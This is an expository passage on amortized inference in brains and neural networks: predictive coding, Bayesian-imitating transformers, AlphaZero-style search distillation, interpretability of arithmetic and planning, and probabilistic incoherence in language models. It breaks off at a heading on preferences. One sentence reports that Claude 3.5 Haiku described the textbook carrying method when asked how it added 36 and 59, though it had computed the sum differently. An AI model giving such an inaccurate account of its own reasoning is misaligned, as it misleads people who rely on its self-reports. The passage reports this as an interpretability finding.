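Speed is also a problem for vision. In predictive coding, an influential theory of the brain's visual areas, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lowest layer's activity is the image itself. The brain adjusts its estimates of the hidden causes of the image until the predictions fit. This usually takes many rounds, which seems too slow, since people can recognize many things within about 150 milliseconds of seeing them.

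Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid predictive coding*, propose that the brain makes a fast learned guess and then corrects it. Beren Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortized optimization, is one of the paper's authors. Their network works in three stages:

1. The image passes upwards through the layers once. At each layer, a learned function turns the activity below into a guess at the hidden causes. This is amortized inference.
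2. Each layer predicts the activity below it, and the network repeatedly adjusts the guesses to reduce the errors in those predictions.
3. Once the guesses settle, the network changes its connections. The downward connections learn to predict the layer below more accurately, and the upward connections learn to produce the settled values at the first attempt.

For a single hidden cause $\mu$, and with all the variances set to 1, the second stage reduces

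$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x - f(\mu)\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu - \bar{\mu}\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the observed signal, $f(\mu)$ is the signal that the cause should produce, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the value expected beforehand. The first term is the error in predicting the signal, and the second is the departure from prior expectations.

Suppose that a lamp of strength $\mu$ produces a signal of $2\mu$, the expected strength is 3, and the signal is 10. The signal alone suggests a strength of 5, and the best compromise between this and the expected strength is 4.6. With a step size of 0.1, each adjustment halves the remaining distance to 4.6. The network needs seven adjustments to get within 0.05 of the answer if it starts from 0, but only two if it starts from a learned guess of 4.4. Afterwards the upward connections learn from the difference between 4.6 and 4.4, so the next guess for a similar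 signal will be better. The slow process trains the fast one, as Daw and colleagues suggested for planning and habits.

Given 100 rounds of correction, the network classified MNIST images of handwritten digits as accurately as standard predictive coding. With only 10 rounds, it still did about as well, while the standard version failed to learn. When the network could stop as soon as its prediction errors were small enough, it needed fewer rounds as training went on, and eventually none.

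The slower process mattered most when the network had little experience. With only 100 training images, the full network still performed well, but its fast guesses alone were poor. The researchers also trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and then switched to the digits 5 to 9. The number of correction rounds rose sharply after the switch because the fast guesses were no longer close.

The extra correction did not make the network's answers right, however. Just after the switch, it settled on stable interpretations with small prediction errors but couldn't classify the digits it had not seen before. Its slower process also relies on learned connections, which held no information about the new digits. The amount of correction is therefore a useful sign of how unfamiliar an image is, but a small final error does not show that the answer is right. Similarly, the rat can be certain about the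 lever and still be wrong.

The simulations used small images of single digits. The network's accuracy was below the usual level for MNIST, which the researchers attribute to training it mainly to generate images. The simulations show that the method can work, but not that the brain uses it.

### Evidence from the brain

The evidence from neuroscience broadly fits the proposal. As Tschantz and colleagues summarize it, visual processing begins with a sweep of activity up through the visual areas that lasts about 150 milliseconds. Slower, recurrent activity follows, in which signals also travel back down and within areas. The first sweep seems to be enough for the gist of a scene and for simple object recognition. Recurrent activity increases when objects are ambiguous, partly hidden or degraded, and one brain-imaging study found more of it during harder perceptual tasks. A network that spends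 longer correcting poor guesses should show the same pattern.

The network also implies that recurrent activity should fade when a familiar image stays still. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge this possible criticism, and reply that eye movements and fluctuations in the brain mean real input is never completely still. They also note that the two stages would be much less distinct with moving, natural input than in experiments that flash a single picture.

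The timing does not reveal what the brain is computing. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) brings together researchers who describe vision as a learned mapping from images to their causes and others who describe it as inference with a model of how causes produce images. They agree that the algorithm of primate vision is still unknown. They also warn that no single feature of the processing is enough to identify either view, because a learned mapping can use recurrent connections, and a network with a single upward pass can in principle approximate inference in a model as closely as desired. Hybrid predictive coding would produce more recurrent activity for a half-hidden object, but a recurrent network that only learned to classify objects might do so too.

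Some behavioural evidence for reuse in perception doesn't depend on timing. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, cite experiments in which people's first decision about something they saw biased their later estimate of the same quantity. Someone who had decided that a pattern was moving left, for example, might then estimate its direction as further left than the image warranted. Koblinger and colleagues interpret this as a form of amortized inference in which the brain treats its earlier conclusion as if it were an observation. This saves the work of keeping several possibilities in mind, but it discards the uncertainty in the first decision, so a doubtful guess can influence the next judgement as much as a clear view would.

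## What trained networks store: shortcuts and learned search

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of the brain activity behind a choice. Researchers can read every weight and intermediate value in an artificial network, change one, and run the same input again. They can also choose the training data, and in some experiments they pick data for which they can compute the exact answer to every query.

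### Networks trained to imitate exact inference

The prior-data fitted networks mentioned earlier are useful here because their developers choose the prior. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, gave the training recipe, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random task from the prior, such as a curve that relates two quantities.
2. Generate a small dataset from the task, such as twenty noisy points on the curve.
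3. Hide the output of one point, give the network the rest, and have it output a probability distribution for the hidden value.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss on the hidden value, and start again with a new task.

Language models train on the same loss, so here too the exact Bayesian prediction under the prior the developers chose achieves the lowest loss. The developers only need a program that generates data from that prior.

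After training, the network takes a new dataset as input and outputs the prediction in one forward pass. Its weights stay the same, so all learning about the new dataset has to happen within that pass. Müller and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose attention layers let each item in the input use information from the others.

They first tested it on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves. For some of these priors a formula gives the exact posterior, and the network's predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from it. For harder priors with no formula, the network predicted better than two standard approximations, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*,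 extended the method from predictions to whole posteriors, and reported samples about as good as those from standard methods that start afresh on each dataset.

A network could do well on such tests by remembering similar datasets. To exclude this, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used tasks with far too many possibilities to memorize. In one, each sequence follows a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, chosen from about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the partner of the next input. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so the exact answer gives each a probability of 20%. The uncertainty in the transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. A network of the same size without attention was off by 1.85 bits.

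In another task, a hidden state changes at random and each state produces symbols with its own probabilities, as when rainy nights come in runs and an observer sees only the lawns. The exact answer requires updating a belief after every symbol. Agarwal and colleagues trained the transformer on sequences of 20 symbols, and its average error at that length was 0.000075 bits. The error was 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50. They take its smooth growth, with no jump after the twentieth symbol, as strong evidence that the network had learned a general updating rule, but the error at 50 symbols was still nearly 400 times the error at 20. Another transformer of about the same size, which they trained to compare architectures, was off by 0.049 bits even at the training length, so the near-perfect match depends on how the training went.

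### Where the match breaks down

The networks do worst on data that was unlikely under their training distribution. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained a network on step functions, which are flat lines with a single jump up or down. On data that was likely under this prior, the network stayed close to the exact posterior. As the researchers made the data less likely, the network switched to predicting the value of the nearest data point. This shortcut gives a reasonable answer for most curves, and the network switched to it well before the data became impossible under the prior.

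Following the exact posterior doesn't help if the prior is wrong. In an example from Müller and colleagues, the prior allows only two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time, but the real coin is fair. Suppose half of the flips are heads. After four flips, an exact reasoner estimates the chance of heads at 47%. After 100, the odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of the 60% coin, so the estimate rises to 60%, which is worse despite the extra data. A network that matched this posterior perfectly would make the same mistake, even though its answer would be correct by the standard of its training.

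In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) tested a current network design on more realistic data. Small random neural networks generated the labels, and in one version the inputs resembled real tables. For each test task, the researchers ran 24 long Markov chains as a reference. This sampling method gets closer to the exact posterior the longer it runs, but it needs far more computation. The fitted networks predicted almost as well as the reference on datasets of 4 to 4,096 examples.

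On datasets of 1,024 examples or more, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the remaining divergence, and these inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes. The Markov chains also disagreed most there, so for any single input it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the network. The network's total error was still several times the reference's. When the researchers multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 and 3, so that values rare in training became common, the gap widened each time on all but the smallest datasets.

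Hülskamp and colleagues also trained several networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training data, and compared their answers on real datasets. With one design, two networks disagreed on 9.1% of answers after training on about 10,000 artificial datasets, and further training on many more reduced this only to 7.6%. They think the disputed inputs are probably rare under the prior and so barely affect the training loss. The 1% base rate in the invented disease example was rare in the same way.

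Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) also discuss this weakness in *Position*, which argues that such networks will take over most Bayesian prediction. Most priors favour simple functions, so most of the training effort goes into simple datasets. Müller and colleagues suggest generating hard datasets more often than the prior would.

Some failures come from the architecture, so more training would not remove them. The original design takes weighted averages over the examples and ignores their order. An average over ten identical examples is the same as an average over one, so the network can't tell ten heads in a row from a single head. But if every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, the chance of another head should be 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten. A later design avoids this problem by adding random noise to the inputs so that they differ.

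Another check doesn't require an exact posterior. Imagining data shouldn't, on average, make someone using Bayes' rule more certain. If a person gives rain a 60% chance today but expects, on average, to give it 70% after hearing a forecast, one of the two figures is wrong. Müller, Reuter and colleagues had a network generate data from its own predictions, add them to its input, and predict again. Its uncertainty shrank slightly over the first few steps, as if its guesses had been real observations, and then settled. The experiment was small, but the network's predictions were incoherent even though it was trained only to approximate coherent answers.

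### Training on the results of search

Nobody has a program that generates chess positions together with their best moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, gets its training answers from its own search. It plays against itself with one network that gives two outputs for a position. The policy is a probability for each legal move, and the value is an estimate of who will win. For every move in a training game, the program goes through a loop:

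1. **Propose.** The network gives each legal move a probability.
2. **Search.** The program explores continuations about 800 times, starting from the current position each time and adding a new position to a tree.
3. **Play.** It usually plays one of the moves that it explored most, and the game goes on.
4. **Learn.** After the game, training moves the policy towards the share of visits that each move received, and the value towards the game's actual result.

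In the second step, the program follows the move with the highest score at each position in the tree. The score is

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions reached through this move, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of visits to the move and to the position, and $c$ sets how much to explore. At first the program tries moves with high $P$. As a move is visited more, the second term shrinks, and further visits depend more on $Q$.

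Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first turns out to lose a piece four moves later, and the search's 800 visits end up divided as 200, 560 and 40. The training target is then 25%, 70% and 5%. In similar positions, the network will then give the second move a higher probability without any search, so the search will start from a better guess and can look deeper.

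The policy therefore amortizes the search, much as Daw and colleagues suggested that a planner might train habits. But the network doesn't learn everything the search finds. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program built on the same loop, reached a rating of 5,185 in 2017. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

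Developers of language models use a similar loop, with a long chain of thought in place of the tree. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program keeps those that end in a correct answer, and training makes such solutions more likely. This amortizes the work of finding a good line of reasoning, but the model still has to write the reasoning out. The same is true when developers use one model's reasoning to train another. In 2025 DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with its reasoning model R1, and the smaller models learned to write long chains of thought too.

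To amortize the reasoning, the training data must pair the question with the final answer and leave out the steps. The model then has to do in a few forward passes what previously took hundreds. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber did this gradually, removing a few written steps at a time during training. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. When trained in the ordinary way on answers alone, it could not get beyond four digits.

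Training a model to skip intermediate steps does not always work. Also in 2024, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta had a model answer questions using several slow methods, kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, and trained the model to give those answers immediately. The model learned to skip the extra steps when they consisted of rephrasing the question or setting aside irrelevant text, but it failed to do without a chain of thought on school mathematics problems. This failure doesn't prove that a forward pass can't do the calculation, because Deng's result shows that the way developers remove the steps matters.

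### Arithmetic inside a language model

Knowing that a network was trained with these methods does not tell us what its weights contain. Ordinary language models learn arithmetic from text, and researchers have traced how some of them answer sums without writing out the steps. The obvious possibilities were that the models used the method taught in school or a memorized table.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models solve simple sums using neither a general algorithm nor memorized answers. They located the small set of neurons that most affected a model's answers and recorded which numbers activated each one. Most responded to a simple pattern, such as one number falling within a certain range or the result having a certain last digit. Each neuron then raised the probability of some answers that fitted its pattern. For example,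 one neuron near the end of a model most strongly promoted the outputs 5, 005 and 05, and the researchers classified it under results between 4 and 6, though it also promoted several numbers with no obvious connection, such as 948 and 891. None of these neurons computes a sum, but the right answer gets the most support because it fits more of the patterns than any other number. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

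*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, as a memorized 6 + 9 = 15 would. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of carrying the 1, which was not how it had calculated the sum.

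The path for last digits was active both in questions written as sums and in other kinds of text where the next number depended on an addition. A model that uses one set of rules across these settings is less likely to give conflicting answers to the same sum than a model with a separate set for each. Sharing may also increase with model size. Anthropic reports that the proportion of internal features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

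The same researchers found planning in a task where they had expected none. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the second line began, rather than only when the model reached the end of that line and needed a rhyme. The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

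This evidence is stronger than a correlation because changing the internal value changed the output. However, the method replaces parts of the model with a simpler approximation, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Choosing a rhyme in advance takes one step of foresight, but chess can take more. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) looked for such foresight in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses the AlphaZero loop. The study removed the tree search and examined only the policy network, which has 15 layers and rates moves in a single forward pass. The network handles each of the 64 squares as a separate item, so the researchers could examine what it stored about each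 one.

In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's future move should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers slightly altered each position, ran the network on both versions, and copied the internal values for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original one.

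In the tenth layer, disturbing the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square of the first move, disturbing even the most damaging of the other 61 squares lowered them by only 0.55. In another test, the researchers set to zero a single number, out of about 1.5 million, that controls how much information flows from the square of the third move to the square of the first. This lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The researchers could also read the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

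The tests of Leela's chess network used positions where look-ahead was likely. Of 900,000 puzzles, they included only the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. The results therefore show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does. The results were also weaker for puzzles without a capture on the square of the first move, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play, but both varied widely between positions.

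A network that looks ahead may still not play the move its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles that Leela's network appears to solve and then "forget": the correct move leads in the middle layers, but the final layers rank another move higher. The paper repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to check whether the look-ahead had failed, and concludes that learned priors overrode it. Counting pieces gives the right judgment in most positions, but it makes a winning sacrifice look like a blunder.

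### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it at each step of the game. From this state they could predict the network's actions about 50 steps in advance, and changing the plan stored there changed the network's actions.

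The network's plan grew longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network often began by moving the player in a circle, a habit that training had rewarded. Circling achieves nothing in the game, but it gives the network more steps of computation before the first push.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how the network builds its plan. It keeps several maps of the level, one or more for each direction. A high value at a square on the "right" map means that a box on that square will go right. If a box is on the third square of a corridor and its goal is the sixth, the finished plan has high values on the "right" map at squares three, four and five. The weights extend a plan by shifting these values one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the goal, until the two ends meet. Walls block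 a plan by producing negative values.

The training was model-free, like the learning behind a rat's cached values, yet it produced weights that encode where a push leads. "Model-free" describes how the weights change, which does not establish what they end up computing. The distinction between planning and caching systems is therefore less useful for large networks than for the simple learning rules psychologists use to describe rats.

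### Where a shortcut becomes a search

Few of these networks rely on shortcuts alone, if a shortcut means a stored answer. Even the bag of heuristics correctly answers sums that the model has probably never seen. None of the forward passes counts as search in AlphaZero's sense, because AlphaZero's tree can keep growing for as long as there is time. The chess network looks ahead through a fixed number of layers. The Sokoban network is in between, since it can move in circles to get more time to compute.

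A more practical distinction is what a network can adapt to without further training. The network that learned pairings can handle any pairing, because every training sequence had a new one. The Sokoban network handles new arrangements of walls and boxes, and Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve levels much larger than those it had trained on. But the rules of the game were the same in every level. If each push moved a box two squares instead of one, the network would presumably still extend its plans by one square, making them wrong. A search program that takes the rules as input would only have to be given the new rule.

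A network can build into its weights whatever stayed constant during training, but for each query it has to work out the things that varied. The Sokoban network does plan, but its planning is also amortized, because its weights store how boxes move.

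## Inconsistency across contexts in language models

A language model answers every question with the same fixed weights, and ordinary training scores its predictions one at a time. Nothing in that process compares its answers to two related questions, so the answers can disagree. Researchers use the word "inconsistency" for five different faults, and each has its own test:

| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
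| Variation between runs | Give the model the same prompt several times and see whether the answer changes. |
| Sensitivity to wording | Ask the same question in different words and see whether the answer changes. |
| Incoherent probabilities | Ask separately for the probabilities of related events and check whether they obey the rules of probability. |
| Incoherent preferences | Offer options two at a time and look for a cycle, such as Athens over Berlin, Berlin over Cairo and Cairo over Athens. |
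| Conflict between settings | Compare an answer with what the model says or does about the same matter in another task or conversation. |

A perfectly repeatable system can still be inconsistent. For example, a lookup table might always return 60% for "What is the chance of rain tomorrow?" and always return 45% for "How likely is it to rain tomorrow?" This is context-bound inconsistency, which means giving conflicting answers or choices on equivalent problems because their wordings or settings differ.

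Given the same text, a network computes essentially the same probabilities for the next word every time, so a shared mapping does not by itself produce variation between runs. Answers vary because the software picks among the likely words at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable word. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from this variation, does not measure whether the model's judgements contradict each other.

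### Equivalent wordings

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in standard tests without changing the right answers. It introduced typos, deleted minor words, added spaces or quotation marks, inserted irrelevant phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to individual words lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it would probably do better in ordinary use.

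To separate hard questions from sensitivity to wording, the researchers split the variance of a model's results in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{differences between versions of a question}}$$

For version $P$ of question $D$, $Y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gets one question right in all ten versions and another in only five of ten. The total variance of $Y$ is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the two questions and 0.125, or two thirds, from differences between versions of the same question.

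In the real tests, the differences between versions accounted for about half the variance in most open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, removed most of that randomness by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. They had models sort texts into categories, using 30 versions of the instructions, and scored each text by

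$$S = -\frac{\sum_c p_c \ln p_c}{\ln C}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of versions that led to category $c$, and $C$ is the number of categories. The score is 0 if the wording never changes the answer and 1 if the answers spread evenly over all categories. With six categories, a text that gets one answer from 28 versions and another from the remaining two scores 0.14. In a task with six categories of question, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.127 and Mixtral averaged 0.223. These models are now old, but the study shows that a nearly repeatable system can be sensitive to wording.

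Not every test finds that changing a prompt's format or wording affects a model's answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reviews earlier work in which accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between equivalent formats, while *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts and found no reliable shift in four models' choices. One of its prompts describes rain falling on an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat, and asks which to deal with first. The test compared how often each model put the living creature first overall, so changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out. The paraphrases also followed set templates.

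*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with better average results were also less affected by changes of style. Some of this is probably a ceiling effect, since a prompt that nearly always works has little room to vary. The more stable prompts tended to use specialist terms and give explicit instructions.

A shared, limited mapping would produce sensitivity to wording. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion, which estimates how a function's output changes after a small step in its input. If $x$ and $x'$ are the lists of numbers that represent two wordings, then

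$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot (x' - x)$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ measures how steeply the output changes near $x$. The two answers will be close if the wordings have similar representations or the function is nearly flat between them. Training on many phrasings of the same question should flatten the function, but rare phrasings have little effect on the training loss. This could explain why typos hurt Claude Opus 4.5's performance more than fluent paraphrases did, although typos also make text harder to read.

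### Probabilities that should fit together

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models' probabilities obey the law of total probability. In one question, a textile plant may close, and a newspaper that has reported on it is either careful or careless. Given the records in the prompt, the exact probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

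Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its other answers. For an event $X$ and a hidden fact with possible states $z$, the probability that the model's own parts imply is

$$D = \sum_z \hat{P}(z)\,\hat{P}(X \mid z)$$

and the gap is the difference between the log-odds of the direct answer $\hat{P}(X)$ and the log-odds of $D$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

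Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to tell whether a gap came from unstable answers or a lasting contradiction. If a question's gaps are +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1, they average zero, and the answers are unstable. If they are +0.4, +0.5 and +0.3, they average +0.4, and the contradiction persists. The persistent gap in the table is the typical size of a question's average gap, corrected for the noise that remains in an average of three.

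| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from instability, which averaging several answers would reduce. Much of Gemini's persists however the question is asked. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most questions but far off on a few, and the persistent gap gives large errors more weight than the average gap does.

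These estimates are rough because the persistent gaps come from only 57 questions. The data clearly show a persistent gap for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the true gap for Claude Opus 5.5 could be as high as 0.14.

On questions from the simpler families that included every number and so needed only calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest on questions about claims with several linked parts, where the evidence was described in words such as "almost always". These averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

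Answers with large gaps were also less accurate. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap can help identify an unreliable answer when nobody knows the right one.

Older models made errors that resembled people's. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

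$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The sums were close to zero when they had as many positive as negative terms, and too high when they had more positive ones. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this pattern, because each extra positive term adds a bias towards one half. But a system that answered 50% to everything would also produce it, so we can't infer from the pattern how the models reach their answers.

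Potash found no such common bias in current models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its answers for the parts implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. The two studies tested different rules of probability, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Betting against a model

The Dutch book described earlier can also measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked about 14 overlapping ranges, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

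In one especially incoherent case, the answers were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for either of the two, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Someone trading at prices set by these probabilities can buy tickets on the small fall and the small rise and sell one on the combined range. If each winning ticket pays a third of a dollar, this earns 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

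The general measure is the largest profit that anyone can guarantee with a total stake of one dollar:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \;\min_j \;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum gives the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum gives the bets that do best in that worst case. The result also measures how far the answers are from coherence. In the example, moving each answer by 1.1 percentage points makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment is enough.

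The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between them. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of questions, and averaging the runs improved its coherence only slightly. Its answers contradicted one another in a repeatable way, like those from the lookup table for rain.

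Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier used a different kind of market, in which a trader is paid for moving a price towards the truth. A trader who changes the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ gains $\log p - \log p_0$ dollars if the event happens, and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. The forecaster's probabilities set the starting prices, and the measure of inconsistency, called the arbitrage metric, is again the largest gain that a trader can guarantee. For an event $x$ and its opposite, it works out as

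$$-2 \log\Big(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1 - F(\text{not } x))} + \sqrt{(1 - F(x))\,F(\text{not } x)}\Big)$$

where $F$ is the forecaster's probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rain 50% and no rain 60%. A trader who moves these prices to about 45% and 55% gains one cent whether or not it rains. A forecaster who gives an event 89% and its opposite 1% is also ten points away from a total of 100%, but the guaranteed gain is nearly six cents, because the logarithm makes errors close to 0% and 100% more expensive.

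Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to questions from prediction markets and news articles, and counted a gain of one cent or more as a failure. On the market-based questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite. It also failed 56% of the checks that compared two phrasings of one question, though some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. When one event implied another, 27% of its answers broke the rule that the implied event must be at least as probable. A forecaster who always answered 50% would pass all three checks, so finding a poor forecaster takes several different checks.

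A limited mapping shared across questions would produce incoherent probabilities, because it approximates each answer separately and the errors need not match. But a perfect predictor of text might also produce them by copying the incoherence in people's judgements, so incoherent answers alone are not enough to show an amortization gap.

### Learning from imagined data

Someone using Bayes' rule should not, on average, change a prediction after imagining more data. Suppose again that half of all coins are fair and half always land heads. After one head, the probability that the next flip is heads is 5/6. Now imagine that flip. If it is heads, the probability of another head rises to 9/10. If it is tails, the coin must be fair, and the probability falls to 1/2. The average, weighted by how likely each imagined flip is, has not moved:

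$$\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{9}{10} + \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

This is the martingale property. For data whose order carries no information, it says that the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = P(x_{n+k} \mid x_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k$$

If a model instead raised its prediction to 95% after an imagined head, the average would be 87.5%. The model would have become more confident of heads because of data it made up.

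Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models follow Bayesian inference when they learn in context, meaning that they pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights. They gave models 50 coin flips, had them generate more, and compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 did not always. When they generated 100, more models drifted outside it.

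The drift over 100 flips is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small chance of losing track at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per flip, a model would lose track at least once in 63% of such sequences. Falck and colleagues knew of this problem and used shorter sequences for their other tests. In one, the models were given 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve and generated 50 more, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the Bayesian results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from them on short written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

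Such failures matter if someone uses a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a language model generates the other 50 results, the conclusion about the drug can depend on the order in which the model generates them, although that order is irrelevant to whether the drug works.

A mapping that only approximates Bayesian prediction would fail in the same way, because its small errors feed into its later predictions. All the language models Falck and colleagues tested are now old, so we can't infer from their results how current models would do.

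### Preferences

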